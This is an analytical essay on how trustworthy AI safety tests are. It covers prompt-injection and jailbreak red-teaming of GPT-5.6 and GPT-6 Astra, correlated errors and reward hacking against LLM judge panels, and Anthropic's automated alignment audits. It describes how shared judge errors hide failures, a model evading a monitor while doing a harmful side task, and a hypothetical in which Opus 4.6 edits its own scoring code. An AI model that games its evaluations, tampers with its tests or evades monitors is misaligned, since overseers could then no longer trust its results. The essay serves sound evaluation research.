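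Even *q1* requires a positive control, a model known to have the fault, so that testers can check that their method finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the fault.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Published figures are often unclear about this. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each prompt. Users receive individual answers, but the report doesn't give enough information to work out how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

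### Testing GPT-5.6 with the attacker that trained it

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how much the choice of attacker matters. The company used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then used GPT-Red again to test it. According to OpenAI's post on GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

GPT-Red would easily pass a positive control, since it could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.6 had trained on the finished GPT-Red's attacks, and those earlier models had not. Such training may teach the target to ignore planted instructions in general, which is the fix OpenAI wants. Or it may teach the target to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to write, while leaving weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't exploit. Either would produce a very low failure rate.

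Training on the attacker lowers *q1*, because an unsafe model that has learned the attacker's habits will withstand it almost as often as a safe one does. Suppose the chances of 90% and 10% fall to 5% and 1%. The ratio for one failed campaign then rises from 0.11 to 0.96, so a result that was strong evidence becomes almost no evidence. A developer who estimated *q1* on an older model would not notice the change. Kaur makes the same point about models that behave differently when they detect a test.

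The self-play experiments that preceded GPT-Red offer some evidence for this concern. Wallace and colleagues tracked an attacker's success against one defender over a long training run. The success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist the current strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. A test during one of these dips would have shown a low failure rate shortly before new attacks began to work. OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red by the time it used the attacks on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still revise its drafts during the test, but it could not train further to learn the new target's weaknesses.

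### How the GPT-5.6 figures compare

The 0.05% is the lowest of several failure rates that OpenAI has reported from attacks that worked at least sometimes. On attacks, datasets and domains that the company kept out of training, the share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so its failure rates were between 11% and just under 50%. The table gives the main results as failure rates.

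| Test of GPT-5.6 | Type of injection | Share of attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios kept out of training | Direct | 0.05% |
| Recorded attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning | Direct | 4.1% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios like those of the 2025 contest | Indirect | 3.77% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | Indirect | 11% to just under 50% |
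| Recorded human attacks from the 2025 contest | Indirect | 0% |

The difference between 0.05% and 50% can't be used to measure how much circularity improves the model's results, because the two figures differ in too many other ways. The 0.05% comes from direct injections, while the held-out tests used indirect ones. Indirect injections are harder for GPT-5.6 even when GPT-Red writes both kinds, as the 3.77% shows. OpenAI also chose some of the held-out attacks because they had worked well before, whereas the 0.05% includes all of GPT-Red's failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues also warn that errors in the labels and grading sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%, which would make the held-out results look somewhat worse than they are.

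OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the success rate in the GPT-Red tests as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender, so every unsuccessful draft lowers it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a rate of 3.77%, or about one success in 27 queries. That could mean that GPT-Red breaks every scenario after about 27 tries, or that it breaks one scenario in 27 on every try and never breaks the others. A company deciding whether a determined attacker could get into its email agent would want to know which. The article also cautions that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. The tests could overstate the danger because OpenAI ran the contest scenarios without the additional protections that surround its products.

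### What OpenAI held out

To address circularity, OpenAI keeps part of the test out of training. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the half that worked less often and tested it on the other half. They also held one whole dataset out of training within each broad type of task, such as web search, along with the entire domain of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with extensive access to tools.

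In each of these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks and did better than earlier OpenAI models. This is good evidence that the training taught something more general than a list of known attacks, but weaker evidence about attackers other than GPT-Red. GPT-Red produced both the stronger and the weaker half of the attacks, so any type of attack it never tries would be missing from both. Holding out the coding domain tests whether the defence works in an area it wasn't trained on, which matters a great deal in practice, but the attacker is probably still a familiar one.

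When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader had marked one attack as successful, but a person inspected it and found that the grader was wrong. If the grader had instead missed a successful attack, there would have been no flagged result to inspect.

The 100% result is less impressive than it sounds. People had aimed these attacks at other models in late 2025, and many were unreliable even against those. A fixed set of old attacks also has a low *q1* against a new target, because nobody has adapted them to it. The test shows that those attacks no longer work on GPT-5.6, but not what the same people would achieve with a few weeks to work on it.

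OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's next flagship model on a set of recorded jailbreaks. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used for training. Astra refused at high rates on this set, but the comparison puts older models at a disadvantage because the attackers wrote the prompts to beat them. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores were to be expected. A separate test used attackers that hold a conversation and adapt to the replies. OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training, and Astra again improved on earlier models. OpenAI scored this test more strictly, counting Astra as successful at a given number of attempts only if it withstood all of them, which avoids the dilution in the per-query rates.

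Tests with GPT-Red now produce almost no failures to study. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections and 99.99% of its direct ones. Because OpenAI again used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, these scores have the same two possible explanations as before.

### What outside attackers found

A test that finds nothing is most informative when the attackers come from outside the company, because the target has not trained on their methods and they don't share the developer's habits. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially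 succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

The 0% result confirms that OpenAI fixed one known jailbreak. It is weak evidence about others because OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards in response to that very attack. GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red is limited evidence for much the same reason. The UK AISI tested the model in several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs in between, and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

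This doesn't mean that an ordinary criminal could do the same. The institute's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, none of which a real attacker can see. That access would also have made a clean result much stronger evidence, because testers who have it are likely to find a jailbreak if there is one. When OpenAI published the system card in July 2026, no round had produced a clean result.

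## AI models as judges, and the errors they share

Every attack success rate depends on which attempts are counted as successes. In large automated tests a judge model usually decides this, so its mistakes affect the rate. People may check the answers the judge flags, but hardly anyone reads the thousands it passes.

### How a judge works

A judge receives the output it has to score and a rubric that describes what each score means. It may also get the question that prompted the output and a few examples that people have already graded. It returns a yes or no, a number on a scale, or a choice between two answers.

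Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, give the example of a researcher who grades open-ended answers from 1 (completely off-topic) to 10 (deep understanding). One question asks which part of their aircraft statisticians decided to reinforce in the Second World War. An answer that only names the areas with the fewest bullet holes might get 3 points, while one that also explains that planes hit there often never came back would get 9 or 10. After grading 100 answers by hand, the researcher gives a model the rubric and some graded examples.

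Researchers use AI models as judges because people can't grade answers fast enough. In 2022, Perez and colleagues' attacker model drew half a million answers from its target. A person grading one answer a minute would need more than 8,000 hours to get through them, about four years of full-time work. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* likewise gives the cost and slowness of human grading as the reason researchers automate it.

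Some of a judge's mistakes are random and tend to cancel out over many answers, but others are systematic. According to the institute, judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family and can also favour longer answers, particular styles or certain keywords. Position matters too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models chose between pairs of answers, and all nine leaned towards the answer labelled A even though the prompt warned them against it. A preference for length could distort a safety test if the judge rated a long, confident and useless reply to a dangerous request as more harmful than a short, accurate one.

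### Mistakes that models have in common

A judge may favour models related to it because it makes the same mistakes as they do. Without an answer key, it has to compare an answer with its own, so it will pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

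Two good models agree whenever both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

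Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would tend to pick the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct. The reason for the overlap matters less to a tester, because a judge that picks the same wrong answer as the target misses the error either way.

Models from the same developer agreed more in their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, but which effect was larger depended on the dataset. On Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points of agreement and a shared base architecture added 7.6, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more. On Helm, which includes many commercial models, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy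 added nearly 14, raising agreement from 60% to 74%. A developer that picks its judge from a rival's best models may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

Two models may also be related without the public knowing. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

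To see how shared errors affect grading, the researchers used the answers of each company's best model as the key for grading all the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, sometimes by much more when they came from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were different.

### What similarity does to oversight

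Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges on free-text answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that high accuracy would not inflate. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their measure, CAPA, subtracts this kind of chance agreement:

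CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Two models that make different mistakes on a question therefore count as disagreeing. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

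Nine AI judges graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Much of that correlation came from accuracy, since better models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

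The common precaution of not letting a model grade its own answers is therefore too weak, because the bias extends to any model that resembles the judge. However, the evidence is correlational. Goel and colleagues point out that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do this.

Goel and colleagues found that similarity also reduces the benefit when one model trains another. In 12 pairings, a stronger model learned from a weaker model's labels, and it improved less on tasks where the two were more alike. An overseer is most useful where it knows something that the overseen model doesn't. But among 130 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers.

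### Why adding judges helps little

A panel of judges looks like an obvious remedy. Suppose that *k* judges score the same answer, that each judge's error averages zero with variance *s*², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average score is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

[*k* *s*² + *k*(*k* − 1) *r* *s*²] / *k*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]

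Adding judges reduces only the second term, so the variance never falls below *r s*². The table gives the error variance of the average as a share of one judge's.

| Number of judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.39 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are as reliable as 1.6 independent judges, and a hundred would be barely better. The formula can also overstate the reliability of panels because it assumes that each judge's errors average zero. If every judge is two points too lenient, their average is also two points too lenient.

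Kohli measured the 0.39 in the table by giving nine models from seven families 1,000 sentence pairs and asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine judges amounted to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against a predicted 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On this evidence, treating a unanimous verdict as conclusive would be a serious mistake.

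The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, so the panel hardly improved on it, and on two further sets of sentences the best judge beat the panel. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a tester needs correct answers to identify the best judge. The average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and estimating the judges' error patterns statistically. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

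Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent shared errors either. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). But the panel had only two same-company pairs, too few to show that a shared company doesn't matter, and a separate test on pairs of chatbot answers found a larger same-company effect. Kohli's main items were ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagree. Judges' mistakes might be more similar, or less, when they grade long conversations for harmful behaviour.

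### When a model searches for the judges' mistakes

The variance formula applies to answers that nobody has selected for their scores. In training and red-teaming, a model often produces many candidate answers and keeps those that score highest, which favors answers that the judges overrate. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure.

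Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, if the judges have no constant bias and extreme errors are suitably rare, a panel is expected to overrate the best of *K* candidates by at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* bounds the spread of the average error. If *v* is estimated from the variance formula, the limit with 100 candidates is 3.0*s* for one judge, 2.4*s* for ten judges with a correlation of 0.6, and just under 1.0*s* for ten independent judges.

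They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 5 and exploit a weakness that inflates every score by three points. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so a panel can look most reliable when all its members make the same error. Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the panel, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer.

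Panels help somewhat in practice. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment with five judges and school-level maths problems, choosing answers with the whole panel instead of a single judge raised the share of correct choices by about three percentage points. No more complex way of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average at picking correct answers. The test was small, and its results are hard to generalise because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

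Attacker models create the same pressure. An attacker that is rewarded whenever a judge reports a failure will learn to provoke false reports if that is easier than causing real failures. OpenAI does not reward GPT-Red for invalid attacks, which guards against one version of this problem, but the safeguard is only as reliable as the programs and judge models that check validity.

### Whether a model can judge its own answers

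Practitioners often accept using the same model to produce answers and to judge them. hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), part of an FAQ on evaluating AI products, says this is usually fine because judging is a different task from answering. It recommends asking the judge narrow yes-or-no questions and checking how many real failures and successes it correctly identifies in a held-out set of human-labelled examples. The FAQ suggests another model only if the judge can't match the human labels.

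Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire who studies search systems, is much more sceptical. In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, she argues that when the prompt that judges an answer closely mirrors the prompt that produced it, the judge shares the blind spots of the system it grades, and the failure goes unnoticed because the scores are high. She argues that no rubric or system message can fix this circularity.

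Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, back this up with data from a 2024 competition between search systems. The researchers used Umbrela, an AI judge that rates how relevant a document is to a query, to reorder each system's results and then to score them. Human assessors agreed that the reordering had improved the results, but they scored twelve of the systems between 0.68 and 0.72 out of 1, while Umbrela gave the same twelve more than 0.95. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of comparisons, more than twice the rate before the reordering.

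The FAQ and Dietz both expect the judge to do a narrow job with human input. The FAQ recommends that people label the test examples. Dietz wants people to decide which facts a good answer must contain, and leaves models the tedious job of finding those facts in each answer. The two differ on whether human labels make it safe to use the same model as both judge and test subject, and the answer depends on which failures the labelled examples include. If a model can't recognise a certain kind of dangerous advice, and the examples include that kind, the judge will score badly against the human labels and the tester will notice. If the examples leave it out, the judge can match the labels perfectly and still miss every real case.

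Umbrela's scores also became misleading only after the systems had used it. A judge that closely matched human labels on last year's model may not work on a model trained to satisfy it. Developers that use their own models as judges in safety audits face the same problem.

### Testing a judge while using it

Researchers often check a judge by measuring how closely its scores match people's. A single agreement figure doesn't distinguish random disagreement from consistent bias, which need different remedies. Dubois and colleagues at the UK AISI propose a statistical model that estimates the judge's biases and the quality of the tested models together.

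In their example, two models, A and B, answer the same 50 questions, and a person and a judge each grade all 100 answers. The statistical model assumes that every score reflects an underlying quality on a continuous scale, which it divides into the ten grades. For each score, that underlying value is:

value = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person, so 2β₁ is the average gap between their scores. The model variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. Fitting the formula to the scores gives a range of plausible values for each β. If the range for β₁ is entirely below zero, the judge is stricter than the person. If the range for β₂ is entirely above zero, model A is better than model B, after allowing for the judge's strictness.

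To test for favouritism, the researcher adds a judge from model B's family and gives each combination of grader and model its own term. These terms show whether each judge scores the model from its own family higher than the other graders do. Adding a term for each question shows whether graders differ more on some questions than on others.

The method can also explain a poor agreement score. In one example, the graders disagreed so much that the usual agreement statistic was below zero. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in how generously people and models scored. A judge that is always two points too strict can still rank two models correctly, but it can misjudge whether a model falls below a fixed safety threshold.

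These examples use only simulated data. They show that the method can recover biases that the researchers put in, but not how large the biases of real judges are. The framework also treats human scores as a form of ground truth.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

For yes-or-no judging, testers can correct the result with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it for failure rates:

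true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge flags 800 of 10,000 answers as harmful, a measured rate of 8%. In tests on labelled answers, it catches 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 6.5%, so about 650 answers are harmful. The judge caught about 520 of them, missed about 130, and wrongly flagged about 280 harmless answers.

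The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how accurately the two error rates were estimated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the error rates in the example came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 10%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because most answers are harmless and a small error in that rate affects all of them. With 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100, the interval narrows to between 4.9% and 8.1%.

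*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge catches 50% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, the correction divides by the difference between those rates, 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

When a judge flags nothing, the measured failure rate is zero and the formula has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an evaluation of AI agents that handle transactions, in which the judge reported no failures in a batch although it could recognise only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a tester knew that the judge had a one-in-five chance of catching any given failure, the rule of three would still give an upper limit on the failure rate, but it would be five times as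 high, at 2.9% instead of 0.57% for 520 answers with no flags. But a judge that catches only one kind of failure in five may never catch the other four kinds, and then a clean result gives no limit on how often those occur.

### When people alone do better

Correcting a judge requires human labels, and when failures are rare, those labels would often be better used to estimate the failure rate directly. In the example, people would have to read about 1,500 randomly chosen answers to find 100 harmful ones. Those 1,500 labels alone would estimate the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, which is more precise than the corrected judge's estimate from 10,000 answers.

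Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected AI judge estimates a failure rate more precisely than the human labels used to correct it would alone. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, and can grade an unlimited number of them, it does so only for failure rates between about 17% and 83%. A judge that is right 99% of the time does so for rates down to about 1%. The researchers also tested seven judges on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None would have given a more precise estimate than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini would have.

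A method called prediction-powered inference combines the human labels with the judge's. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled answers and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the full test and on the labelled answers. The tester can give this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version gives biased results if the labelled answers have a different failure rate from the test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

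Judges are still useful for finding failures, since a judge that flags 800 out of 10,000 answers leaves people far fewer to read.

### Whether human graders share errors

All these corrections treat human labels as correct, but people share errors too. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human labellers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panel of nine models. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item because the data didn't allow individual labellers to be tracked. The estimate also favours people, because the labels came from the same hundred people whose majority defined the right answer, so a mistake made by most of them would count as correct.

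People share some of the judges' biases. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that human annotators sometimes prefer longer answers or answers in a certain position, and that recruiters favour candidates whose skills resemble their own. Human labels are useful mainly because people's mistakes are likely to differ from the models', even if people share some mistakes with one another.

That advantage disappears if labellers just accept the judge's verdicts. Dietz and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp effect. Labellers who see a verdict before they decide may adopt the judge's mistakes, and the judge will then appear more accurate than it is. They should label the answers first and compare their labels with the verdicts afterwards.

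### Keeping a judge calibrated

The number of labelled examples a tester needs depends on the judge's accuracy and the precision the tester wants. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples give a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide if the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and passes 30% of all answers. That may be precise enough to compare two chatbots, but it is far too imprecise to measure rare, dangerous failures.

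Which examples people label matters as much as how many. They have to label some answers that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged answers can't show what it missed. Testers can add examples of known failures to avoid reading thousands of harmless answers, but if those examples are more obvious than real failures, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

Labels also go out of date, and the correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new answers as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a case in which researchers applied error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, and the researchers call the assumption that the rates carried over "plausible but untested". Their estimate of the false-positive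 rate is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs.

The assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next is more likely to fail in safety testing, because developers train new models partly on the failures that judges found in old ones. Suppose a new model's harmful answers are subtler, so a judge that used to catch 80% of them now catches 40%, while still wrongly flagging 3% of harmless answers. If it flags 8% of all answers, a tester using the old figure would report that 6.5% are harmful when the real rate is 13.5%. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model it grades. A judge also needs recalibrating when its provider updates it or someone rewrites its rubric. Outside organisations' judges need the same calibration, since they can make the same mistakes as the developer's.

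## Developers' own models in their safety audits

An auditing agent does more than a judge because it also invents the situation and plays everyone in it except the target. In May 2025, Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment, a study of whether a model has goals or habits its developer doesn't want, with the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The assessment included automated audits. By May 2026, when the company assessed Claude Opus 4.8, other Claude models ran and scored the audit, screened the training records and checked the draft of the published assessment.

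### How an automated audit works

The audit of Opus 4.8 began with about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Anthropic gave each description to two investigator models, for a total of about 2,600 sessions per tested model. One investigator was Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. The other was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic expected to be especially good at provoking misuse because it doesn't refuse harmful requests.

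Suppose a description calls for the target to play an office assistant that comes across signs of fraud. The investigator writes the assistant's standing instructions and a pretend user's messages, and makes up the results of the target's tool calls, such as the contents of a nonexistent mailbox. It can also write earlier replies in the target's name to see whether the target continues a course of action it didn't choose. Because the investigator can rewind a conversation or start again, a single session can contain dozens of conversations.

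Made-up tool results are often unconvincing, so some sessions connect the target to a real but isolated computer. In coding sessions, the investigator can load copies of Anthropic's internal code and continue from the record of an employee's actual work. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added 23 scenarios that begin with real sessions. An automated screening process had picked these sessions because they offered unusually good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work.

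A judge then scores the target on several dozen dimensions, such as willingness to help with fraud, deception of the user, and remarks suggesting that the target suspects a test. The two investigator models also served as judges. Scores go up to 10, and Anthropic publishes the averages.

Averages are useful for comparing models, but they can hide rare and serious failures. Opus 4.8 scored much lower than earlier models on susceptibility to misuse, yet it occasionally gave substantial help to simulated users trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic relies on separate filters to stop this in its products.

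The audit found no failure that, on its own, posed a significant risk of people losing control of the model. If the 2,600 sessions were independent and the judges never missed anything, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.12% on the rate of such failures. The real bound is higher because the sessions share 1,300 descriptions and two closely related investigators.

Petri, the open-source tool that Anthropic released and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains, works the same way on a smaller scale. In a recent comparison, it used 346 scenario descriptions, about a quarter as many as the in-house audit. Its users and tools are all simulated. Its main advantage is that outsiders can run it and choose which models investigate and judge.

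### Trials on models with known faults

In July 2025 Anthropic published trials that tested whether its auditing agents could find faults its researchers had planted in models. In one trial, an agent had to identify a hidden goal that a model had been trained to have. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time, but the rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. In a different trial, an agent that probed models for a wide range of bad behaviour found seven of ten planted behaviours.

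Four independent investigations would achieve about the same result as the pooled one if the pooling agent always recognised the right answer, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is 43%. The benefit of running more copies of one agent is therefore limited, probably because the copies tend to follow the same leads.

These rates also determine how much reassurance a clean audit could have given. If the tester starts with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden goal, and the agent never reports a fault in a sound model, a clean result from an agent that finds 42% of hidden goals lowers that probability to 37%. A clean result from a single investigation lowers it only to 47%. For faults that the agent finds 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability from 50% to 23%.

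Today's investigators are much more capable than those of 2025, so their success rates are probably higher. But planted faults may be a poor guide to natural ones. Researchers can check whether the agent found a fault they planted, but nobody has a list of the faults that training produces by accident.

Anthropic also tests the models that monitor its agents. It instructs a model to complete a long task and a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a monitor that reads the whole record. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded in just over 1% of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 12% when it couldn't. These figures overstate the monitor's reliability, because Opus 4.8 attempted the side task in only about a third of runs at its highest effort setting. Counting only the runs in which it tried, the 1% success rate rises to roughly 3%.

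### The model that debugged its own tests

The clearest case of circularity is in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage on evaluation integrity under time pressure, Anthropic discloses that it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledges that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities." Such a model could, for example, leave a bug in place that lowered its score, making it appear less dangerous.

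The same arrangement can go wrong without any bad intent. Suppose Opus 4.6 misreads a task's instructions and fails the test. When an engineer asks it why it failed, it may blame the scoring program and change the program to accept its misreading. The score then goes up, and the record no longer shows the mistake. A person or an unrelated model might have read the instructions differently and noticed the mistake.

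Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weak if Opus 4.6 helped to maintain the tests meant to detect such goals, because Anthropic would also have found no evidence if the model had tampered with them competently.

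This doesn't make the whole argument circular, because the belief about training methods draws on experience with other models, and the evidence about Opus 4.6 came from several sources. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 lists simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of trial use and external testing. It would be very hard for a model that repairs test scripts at Anthropic to change what outside testers observed.

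The sabotage report also claims that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment, and that it had limited ability to reason opaquely or carry out complex long-term plans. I find this the strongest part of the case for Opus 4.6, but because it rests on the model's limited abilities, it will get weaker with each more capable model.

None of these reasons addresses honest mistakes. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It wrote that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but the passage doesn't describe any. Two obvious precautions are to keep the model under test away from its own scoring code and to have a person approve every change. Using an older Claude model for the repairs would remove the opportunity for self-serving changes, though it might share the newer model's misreadings.

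By early March, Anthropic had lowered three of the scores in the card after a better detector found cheating that the original had missed. The largest change was about a quarter of a percentage point, from 86.81% to 86.57% on a web-search test. Anthropic doesn't link these errors to Claude's debugging, but they show that a check after release can find problems that earlier checks missed.

### When auditor, judge and target are all Claude

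Anthropic used Opus 4.7 in three ways when it assessed the model's successor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8 and rated how concerning they were. It was also the only judge in a test of how well Opus 4.8 follows Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Its helpful-only version was one of the two investigators in the main audit. The two investigators generally agreed, and Anthropic reports that swapping one for the other never reversed a significant difference between models.

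Agreement between two Claude models is weak evidence that they are right. Like the three Gopher models in Perez and colleagues' test, they probably share many assumptions, in this case about what counts as honest, cautious or harmful.

Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that resemble them. Opus 4.8 presumably resembles its judge, Opus 4.7, more than a rival's model or an older Claude does. The judge could therefore be more lenient with Opus 4.8, which would bias comparisons in its favour.

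In Anthropic's constitution test, Opus 4.8 was the best model, or statistically tied with the best, on all 15 dimensions. Anthropic warns that a model that reasons the way its grader does may get good scores for reasons unrelated to the constitution, but it doubts, based on a test of self-preference, that this explains much of the result.

In this test, Claude models scored transcripts of an AI agent that sometimes misbehaved, for example by giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The researchers told the grader that either Claude or another company's model had produced the transcript, and measured how much the score changed on a scale of 0 to 10. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. Opus 4.7 was slightly but significantly more lenient when told the agent was Claude, by up to 0.4 points.

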